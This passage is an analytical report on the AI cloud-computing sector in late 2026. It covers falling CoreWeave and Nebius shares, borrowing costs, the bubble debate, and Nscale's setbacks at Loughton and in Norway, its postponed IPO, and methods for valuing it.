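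CoreWeave (2026) announced with its second-quarter results that it would join the Nasdaq-100, for which it qualified despite losing money. The index is open only to companies listed on Nasdaq, so Nscale gave up this advantage by choosing the New York Stock Exchange.

### The autumn fall in neocloud shares

On 5 November, Sirois (2026) reported in *How These Growth Stories Became Cautionary Debt Tales* that CoreWeave and Nebius shares had both fallen about 40 per cent in a month. A day later, Thoelcke (2026) put the fall at roughly half in *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale*. Much of the fall came in October, although it is often described as a November sell-off.

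Both stocks fell more than 5 per cent on 20 October and fell again six days later, according to EconoTimes' *Three AI Computing Stocks Fall in Early U.S. Trading, Led by Nebius* (2026). Between those dates, Nebius lost 6 per cent despite just arranging a loan from Citi, as Moadel (2026) reported in *Nebius Declines 6% Despite Fresh Citi Financing*. Shareholders had started to find new borrowing more worrying than reassuring.

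CoreWeave's shares fell another 11 per cent on 30 October, and Nebius's fell 9 per cent. *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%* (Moadel, 2026) attributes the falls to unexpected signals about spending from Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Traders wondered who would pay for the new computing capacity if its biggest buyers spent less. Cloudflare, which sells network services, and Snowflake, which sells data software, fell by similar amounts, so investors were selling shares in cloud companies generally.

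Anthropic's approaching IPO may have added to the pressure. Fund managers had to find more than $81 billion for it, and selling other AI shares would have been an obvious way to raise some of that. However, none of the published explanations includes this as a cause.

*CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's results on 10 November temporarily stopped the fall in its share price, after the company beat forecasts and raised its own. Two days later, Nebius's shares fell 14 per cent on its results, according to *Nebius-Quartalszahlen* (2026). Its revenue had risen more than sixfold in a year, but delays at another company's data centre in New Jersey had pushed some income into 2027. Nebius now expected 2026 revenue at the low end of its range of $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion.

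Nscale could face a similar reaction, because it has late projects in Norway and Britain and would have to report on them every quarter. It may also have a small delay in America, where it rents a site in Madison, North Carolina, from the listed company WhiteFiber. Second Order by TKN reported that in early November, work on electrical equipment interrupted WhiteFiber's billing for the first 20 MW at a campus called NC-1, which is almost certainly the Madison site.

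The shares did not recover quickly. On 27 November CoreWeave rose nearly 8 per cent before the market opened, then fell more than 2 per cent once trading began, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Reverse Earlier Advance, Fall More Than 2%* (2026). In early December both companies' shares were still far below their earlier highs, 东方财富网 reported.

CoreWeave's shares were worth about 3.3 times its annualised third-quarter revenue at the late-September price, and two times or less after the fall. Nscale's private funding round in March valued it at about 22 times its revenue on the same measure. Nscale should grow faster, and CoreWeave has far more debt, but a fund manager would need great confidence in Nscale's unbuilt sites to prefer it.

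### What neoclouds pay to borrow

Lenders became more selective too. CoreWeave announced more than $10 billion of unsecured debt and convertible bonds with its second-quarter results. By November, its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, had told analysts that the parent company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at current yields through 2027.

CoreWeave could still borrow cheaply against a good contract. Dina reported that it was preparing a loan tied to customer contracts, with an investment-grade rating and a yield of 7 to 7.5 per cent, about half the yield on its riskier bonds. That implies CoreWeave would pay 14 or 15 per cent to borrow unsecured. Its third-quarter interest bill was equivalent to about 7 per cent of its debt a year, so replacing much of that debt at the higher rate would be ruinous.

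The lower rate is close to the 7.4 per cent at which Nscale would break even in the earlier example of the Monarch contract. CoreWeave has 1.7 GW running and a record that lenders can examine. Nscale has neither, so it would probably pay a higher rate without Nvidia's guarantee.

Nebius's one-year loan from Citi fits the same pattern. It is a bridge loan, which Nebius plans to replace with longer-term borrowing, and Second Order by TKN considers replacing it the hard part. If bond investors don't lend, Nebius will have to pay Citi's rising interest margin, sell more shares or build more slowly. Its one good alternative is advance payments from customers. For the agreements Nebius signed in the third quarter, these payments more than covered the required equipment.

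CoreWeave also expects to raise about $9 billion from customers in prepayments and deposits over three months. In the third quarter, its operations and investments used $7.5 billion more cash than they brought in, and its $2.1 billion in customer advances exceeded all the cash its operations produced, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

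### The argument that it is a bubble

"Bubble" can mean that the industry is building more computing capacity than customers will pay for, or that investors are paying too much for neoclouds, even if customers use every chip. People arguing about it in the autumn often confused the two, and the evidence that investors are overpaying is stronger.

The dispute centres on debt. CoreWeave's operating income in the third quarter was $207 million and its interest expense was $846 million, so Sirois concluded that lenders had earned more from the quarter than shareholders. CoreWeave also plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, nearly three dollars for every dollar of expected revenue. Dina quoted an analyst who called the company "a structurally challenged business". Kerrisdale Capital, an investment firm that had bet against the shares, made a similar case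 in September 2025, describing CoreWeave as a GPU rental business that relied on debt and had little protection from competitors.

A fast-growing company could accept those losses if the chips kept generating revenue after the loans were repaid. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, doubts that they will. In November 2025 he argued that big technology companies were overstating their profits by overestimating how long their chips would last. A $50,000 GPU adds about $8,300 a year to its owner's expenses if the price is spread over six years, as CoreWeave does, and about $16,700 a year if it is spread over three, a difference that can turn a neocloud's profit into a loss.

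Critics also complain that a few customers provide most of the revenue and that chipmakers help finance demand for their own products. Both complaints apply to Nscale as much as to its rivals. Both Nvidia and AMD help finance demand in this way. TensorWave, which buys only AMD's chips, has a lease at Fermi's campus that relies on AMD's credit, so AMD bears some of the risk that TensorWave cannot pay the rent.

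These are good reasons to doubt neocloud shares. They are weaker evidence that companies are building too much, since a company can pay too much to borrow even when demand for its service is strong.

### The reply

Global Data Center Hub, an industry newsletter, argues that demand for computing "is not in question" and that power remains the bottleneck. CoreWeave's head, Michael Intrator, and Nebius's head, Arkady Volozh, argue much the same, though both have an obvious interest in doing so.

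People who doubt there is a bubble can point to several kinds of evidence from 2026, which vary widely in strength. CoreWeave's backlog rose by $28.5 billion in three months, but a backlog is spending that customers have only promised, and some of those customers are AI developers that still depend on investors. Anthropic's IPO shows that such customers can raise enormous sums, but not that they can pay for their computing out of revenue.

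Prepayments are better evidence, because a customer that pays before the chips arrive is risking its own cash. The price of computing is the most persuasive evidence. Sirois reported that Nebius's rates per GPU-hour rose more than 20 per cent between the second and third quarters. If the industry had already built too much, neoclouds with idle chips would have been cutting their prices. However, the figure covers only one company over one quarter, and many of the largest data centres have yet to open.

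Higher prices would help Nscale less than they help Nebius, because Nscale has sold most of its planned capacity at fixed prices and can charge more only for the rest. But higher prices would make Anthropic and Microsoft less likely to leave over a delay.

Scarce power gives neoclouds some protection too. CoreWeave has 4.6 GW of power under contract but only 1.7 GW active. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast in November 2025 because a developer was behind schedule. The customer agreed to extend the contract, so CoreWeave kept the contract's full value. That is encouraging for Nscale, although a customer may be less patient with a supplier that has never finished a large campus.

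For now, the evidence favours the industry's view of demand, since customers want the chips and some are paying early for them. But it also favours the critics' view of the finances, because lenders and suppliers may end up with most of the profit.

### What could change the argument in 2027

CoreWeave will provide an unusually clear test of how well old chips hold their value. Customer contracts for more than 130,000 of its GPUs end in 2027, and its managers think renting them out again could add close to $4 billion a year without new spending. If that is the total rent for those chips, it works out to about $3.50 per GPU-hour. Burry's argument would look much weaker if CoreWeave got that price for chips that are several years old. If it got only half as much, lenders would probably demand faster repayment from every neocloud, including Nscale.

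The argument about debt would weaken if CoreWeave's operating income caught up with its interest expense while the company was still expanding. A larger backlog alone would not settle the argument, because CoreWeave already has plenty of contracts.

Falling rental prices would count heavily against the industry's reply, especially if they fell while several large data centres were opening. Customers refusing to pay in advance, or cancelling late projects instead of extending the deadlines, would also count heavily against it, since a customer with no other supplier would normally wait. A further fall in neocloud shares would be weaker evidence, because interest rates or a general sell-off of technology shares could cause one.

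Monarch will help to show whether power is as scarce as neoclouds claim. About 890 MW of its first phase has no announced customer. If AI developers are as short of electricity as they seem, at least one should sign up for some of that capacity well before the site is due to open in 2028.

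## October to December 2026: lower valuations and a postponed listing

*Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 Nscale still hoped to raise up to $3 billion in an IPO, possibly before the end of the month. *Fast-growing AI startup Nscale doubles Bellevue office footprint to 46K square feet* (Cook, 2026) reported on 8 October that the company had made room for more staff by doubling its lease on an engineering office near Seattle that will not open until 2027. By early December Nscale had restricted hiring, and people familiar with its plans no longer expected a listing in 2026.

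### What investors thought Nscale was worth

According to press reports in October, prospective investors suggested valuing Nscale at $16 billion to $19 billion, while management had hoped for more than $30 billion. The range probably came from private talks with large funds, which a company can hold before it sets a listing price and which don't commit the funds to buy. As potential buyers, the funds had a reason to start low, but that alone can hardly explain a gap of more than $11 billion.

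The range looks higher than the $14.6 billion valuation from Nscale's private round in March, but the price per share would probably have been lower, because Nscale has promised or issued many more shares since then. Adding the shares it gave AIPCorp's sellers brings the March figure to about $15.4 billion. The $3.36 billion of convertible notes will also convert into shares at the listing. If the noteholders get a 15 per cent discount, their shares will be worth about $3.95 billion at the IPO price.

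If investors valued Nscale at $16 billion before any new IPO money, the older shares would be worth about $12 billion, 22 per cent less than in March. At $19 billion they would be worth just over $15 billion, slightly less than in March. At $30 billion they would be worth about $26 billion, nearly 70 per cent more than in March. Any shares Nscale has issued to staff or for Anyscale would slightly reduce the older shares' value in all three cases.

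The investors who bought in March would therefore have broken even at the top of the suggested range and lost money at the bottom, which helps explain why management did not rush to accept. But its bargaining position was weak because neocloud shares were falling and Firmus had just cancelled its own IPO.

### Microsoft leaves Loughton

On 18 October the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had ended its agreement to rent computing capacity at Loughton, Nscale's planned data centre in Essex. Nscale had planned to install the site's first 50 MW of capacity, 23,040 Nvidia GPUs, by the first quarter of 2027, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026). Ingham reported that Microsoft had set aside part of a $30 billion British investment programme for the project. Microsoft was the site's only announced customer, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws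 From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026).

The Telegraph did not give Microsoft's reason but reported that Nscale could not expect grid power until the 2030s. Nscale had expected the connection by the end of 2026, according to Ingham. Later in October, Darren Hardman, who runs Microsoft in Britain and Ireland, linked the decision to Nscale's difficulty securing a reliable power supply, according to *行业风声鹤唳之际仍冲刺纽交所* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 智通财经.

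That explanation is convincing. Microsoft rents mainly to save time, so a site that opens at least three years late is of little use to it. The chips it had ordered for Loughton would also be several generations old by then.

Microsoft initially declined to comment but confirmed the withdrawal on 19 October. A spokesperson said that "this decision relates to a single site" and that the company was still committed to its partnership with Nscale, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Nscale called the relationship "strong and long-term" and blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" that did not affect its other contracts. It said it remained committed to Loughton and was looking at other power sources and other British sites.

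Nscale is right that the problem extends well beyond its own site. Ingham reported that the demand British grid companies had contracted to connect rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Data centres accounted for at least 80 GW of that. Many of these projects may never be built, but they are ahead in the queue of projects that are more likely to be built.

Ofgem, the energy regulator, has proposed that large data-centre developers pay a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a grid connection offer. They would get it back once the site had power and lose it if they left the queue early. A 90 MW project like Loughton would need a deposit of £21 million to £64 million. The proposal could help Nscale if it drove speculative projects out of the queue. But Ofgem's consultation closed only in September 2026, and Nscale would find it harder to justify such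 a deposit without a tenant.

### What Loughton was worth

Microsoft's GB300 order across four sites was reportedly worth $24 billion, according to Wheatley. Loughton was to receive about 12 per cent of the GPUs, so its share was probably worth almost $3 billion. At the average value of Nscale's undelivered contracts, about $77 million per megawatt, the initial 50 MW would be worth just under $4 billion. On either estimate, Microsoft cancelled less than 4 per cent of Nscale's $103.4 billion total. A person familiar with the matter similarly told AFP that Loughton made up only a small portion of Microsoft's agreements with Nscale.

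The total nevertheless rose to $105.8 billion by 12 November. If Nscale had removed Loughton by then, it must have added more than $5 billion of other contracts since August. Some of this may have come from Anthropic, which, 智通财经 reported, used a contractual right in late September to buy more capacity in West Virginia.

Wheatley called the withdrawal a "massive setback", which is an exaggeration if it refers to the money. The withdrawal did more damage to the argument that signed contracts are dependable. Investors could previously only guess how Nscale's biggest customers would respond to a very late site, but in October they learned that one of them, Microsoft, would leave even while it was waiting for Nscale to deliver chips elsewhere.

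There were other signs that Microsoft might want less from Nscale. Microsoft had already dropped its letter of intent for Monarch, and 智通财经 mentions a report that it had decided not to renew a contract in Texas. This is puzzling because Microsoft's main contract there is for chips that Nscale has only recently begun to deliver, if at all. The report may concern Microsoft's option on another 700 MW at the site. If so, the contract total should not change, but Nscale would lose a chance to expand with a customer that can certainly pay.

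Nscale wrote in its amended filing that it expects Microsoft to remain an important customer. Microsoft's purchases of more capacity in Norway and Portugal in 2026 support this. Most likely, Microsoft is keeping most of what it has ordered but has become more careful about ordering more.

### Leaks and a fire in Norway

Nscale had trouble in Norway as well as at Loughton. Its flagship Norwegian site was six months behind schedule in October, with 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW running, according to Bloomberg figures that Dina cites. The planned capacity matches that of Glomfjord, the hydroelectric site where Nscale uses modular buildings. Wheatley reported cooling system leaks, regulatory hurdles and a fire.

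The newest GPUs produce too much heat for fans alone, so AI data centres pump liquid through pipes inside the racks, close to very expensive electronics. When a pipe leaks, engineers may have to shut down the affected racks, find the fault, and check every other joint of the same design. It isn't clear how much of the delay came from the leaks and how much from the fire or the regulators.

A six-month delay to the missing 23.6 MW would postpone about $140 million of revenue, as much as Nscale earned in the first half of 2026. This estimate is based on third-quarter revenue, which works out at about $12 million a year for each megawatt running at the end of August. At that rate, 23.6 MW would bring in roughly $280 million a year.

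Glomfjord should worry investors more than Loughton does. Nscale can reasonably blame the grid for Loughton, but Glomfjord has local hydropower and still did not open on time. Monarch will not depend on the grid either, and its success will rest on the kind of work that went wrong in Norway. Anthropic's building at Monarch will be about 70 times as large as the part of Glomfjord that was running in October.

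### An amendment without a price

On 10 November the Telegraph reported that Nscale was considering moving the IPO to 2027, according to Dobler's *Nscale prüft eine Verschiebung des Börsengangs auf 2027* (2026). Executives were deciding whether to pause preparations for the listing, 界面 reported in *英国AI云服务商Nscale据报考虑推迟350亿美元IPO* (2026). The $35 billion in that headline is the top of the reported valuation target, not the amount Nscale hoped to raise.

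Two days later Nscale filed its amended prospectus. It added estimates for the first nine months of the year and a warning about funding for 2027, but EconoTimes noted that the price range and the number of shares were still blank. 智通财经 presented the filing as a sign that Nscale was going ahead with the listing despite an unsettled market.

The amendment is still consistent with the Telegraph's report, because a company can keep updating its filing while it decides when to sell, and this takes little work compared with starting again. Nscale also had to add a price range before it could begin its roadshow. It had not done so by 12 November, so it could hardly have listed before the end of the month.

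The age of Nscale's accounts made a quick listing even harder. Under US rules, the latest accounts in an IPO prospectus generally can't be more than about 135 days old when the sale goes ahead. Nscale's accounts to the end of June reached that age almost exactly when it filed the amendment, and the new estimates were too provisional to replace them. To list in December, Nscale would have needed to complete its third-quarter accounts, file them, answer any questions from the SEC, and hold a roadshow before the holidays.

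### The hiring slowdown

In November, Nscale's chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, told staff by email that the company would pause hiring for the next few months except for key roles, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in 金融界's *Nscale筹备350亿美元IPO 放缓招聘 主要针对后台职能岗位* (2026). They said he also planned to cut non-essential spending.

Nscale had grown from about 300 employees at the start of the year to about 1,100, some of whom probably came with the companies it bought. Assuming each employee costs $300,000 a year, the whole workforce would cost $330 million a year, half of Nscale's annualised third-quarter revenue. One of the two people said the pause mainly affected back-office staff and did not apply to data-centre construction jobs.

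That exemption makes the pause look more like preparation for public investors than a cash emergency. Nscale's operating costs had risen quickly, and slowing the growth of head-office spending for a few quarters would improve the figures it shows fund managers. The pause still contrasts sharply with the company's plans for its Seattle-area office a month earlier, in early October, when it must have expected to keep recruiting quickly.

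### The move to 2027

On 3 December Bloomberg reported that Nscale had moved the IPO to 2027. According to 东方财富网, Bloomberg's sources expected a listing in the first quarter, most likely in March, but said the date could still change, including to an earlier one. A second 东方财富网 article, *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026), attributes the delay to unsteady investor confidence in AI infrastructure and to construction problems in Britain and Norway.

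As of 6 December Nscale had sold no shares to the public. It has no offer price, no first-day trade and no market value.

Unnamed people are the only source for the details of the postponement, the March date, the valuations and the hiring email. Their accounts of the delay agree with each other and with the state of the filing. Payne had spoken in 2025 of a possible listing late in 2026, but Nscale had never announced a date. The filing confirms the blank price range and the need for more money, and Microsoft and Nscale have both confirmed what happened at Loughton.

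The two reported reasons are connected, since a late data centre makes investors less willing to pay for the next one. Price was probably the deciding factor. Investors still had plenty of money for AI companies, as Anthropic had raised more than $81 billion in November. Nscale might well have found buyers before Christmas if it had accepted $16 billion.

March also fits Nscale's accounting schedule. The company could use third-quarter accounts in a prospectus until about mid-February. After that it would need audited results for 2026, which a company of its size might finish in late February or March. If the IPO were moved earlier, it would most likely take place in January or early February.

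Waiting gives Nscale a chance to present better evidence. Its fourth-quarter revenue should be higher, the first Narvik building might be running, and it might have a guarantee from Nvidia for Monarch. But it has to keep paying for construction in the meantime. If Glomfjord and Narvik are still behind schedule in March, waiting will have strengthened the investors' argument.

### Valuing Nscale by its revenue

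Investors often value a fast-growing, unprofitable company as a multiple of its annual revenue, which they estimate by multiplying the latest quarter's revenue by four. They then compare that multiple with those of similar companies. Nscale's third-quarter revenue was $166.9 million, or about $668 million annualized.

| Valuation | Where it comes from | Multiple of annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
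| $35 billion | Top of the reported target range | 52 |
| $30 billion | Payne's target in a memo to staff | 45 |
| $19 billion | Top of the range investors suggested | 28 |
| $16 billion | Bottom of the range investors suggested | 24 |

Press accounts of the amended filing may contain errors. 智通财经, for instance, reports Nscale's nine-month revenue of $307.5 million as third-quarter revenue. Annualising that number as if it were quarterly would cut every multiple in the table by nearly half.

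CoreWeave's market value in late September was 3.3 times its annualised revenue. That comparison is a little unfair to Nscale, because lenders have a much larger claim on CoreWeave's business than on Nscale's. Adding CoreWeave's $46.9 billion of debt to its market value raises the multiple to about 6.5. Nscale's multiple would barely change, because its cash would roughly cover its loans once its notes converted into shares. Even at $16 billion, Nscale would be almost four times as expensive as CoreWeave relative to revenue.

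But a revenue multiple is a poor way to value a company that has built so little, because it reflects only the few sites already running. It can also change quickly. A $35 billion valuation would have been about 84 times sales based on second-quarter revenue, but three months later the multiple was 52, only because Nscale had more chips running.

Using future revenue produces the opposite problem. Nscale's illustration of its revenue at full capacity is about $18 billion a year, so a valuation of $35 billion would be less than twice revenue. That makes Nscale look cheaper than CoreWeave, but it assumes that Nscale has already raised the money, finished the buildings and kept both of its big customers.

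### Discounting the contracts

A better method is to estimate the cash each contract will leave after costs, discount it for the time investors have to wait, and then allow for the chance that something goes wrong. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, $11 million due in a year is worth $10 million today.

Fenmark, the invented neocloud, has a five-year contract worth $100 million. It pays $50 million for the chips on the day the cluster is due to open. Running costs are $5 million a year, which leaves $15 million of each year's rent, or $75 million in total. The chips are worthless at the end of the contract. Without discounting, the contract makes $25 million. The table shows its value at a 10 per cent discount rate in three situations.

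| | Cash received, at today's value | Cost of chips | Value of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster opens on time | $56.9 million | $50 million | $6.9 million |
| Cluster opens a year late | $51.7 million | $50 million | $1.7 million |
| Customer cancels; Fenmark sells the chips after a year for $35 million | $31.8 million | $50 million | −$18.2 million |

A year's delay cuts the contract's value by three-quarters, even though the customer eventually pays in full. If investors see a 60 per cent chance of the cluster opening on time, a 30 per cent chance of it opening a year late and a 10 per cent chance of the customer cancelling, the contract is worth $2.8 million on average. If they raise the chance of cancellation to 20 per cent and lower the chance of opening on time to 50 per cent, its average value falls to $0.3 million.

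Neither Loughton nor Glomfjord accounts for much of Nscale's contract total, but the two sites could have a disproportionate effect on its valuation. An investor who became slightly more pessimistic about every other site after seeing them could reasonably offer far less for the company.

The same method gives a rough value for all of Nscale's contracts. In its illustration of full capacity, Nscale would earn $13.6 billion a year before interest, tax and depreciation of its chips. That comes to about $77.5 billion over the average contract length of 5.7 years. Nscale still has to spend at least $44 billion, including $30 billion on Monarch and about $14 billion on its other GPUs. Subtracting this leaves $33.5 billion, which happens to be close to the valuation management wanted.

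Discounting at 10 per cent reduces the value of the earnings to about $57 billion, which leaves $13 billion after $44 billion of construction. If every site opened a year late after Nscale had spent the money, only about $8 billion would be left. The construction figure is probably too low, because it assumes $50,000 per GPU and many of the chips still to come are newer models that may cost more.

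However, this calculation leaves out anything Nscale will still own after the contracts end, such as buildings, power plants and older chips, and any customers it has yet to sign. On the same assumptions, a $30 billion valuation would require these to be worth about $29 billion when the contracts end, or two-thirds of the construction bill. The investors' range of $16 billion to $19 billion would require only about $5 billion to $10 billion. Because most of the money goes on chips that lose value quickly, the investors' range is much easier to defend, though it still depends on Nscale opening its data centres on time.
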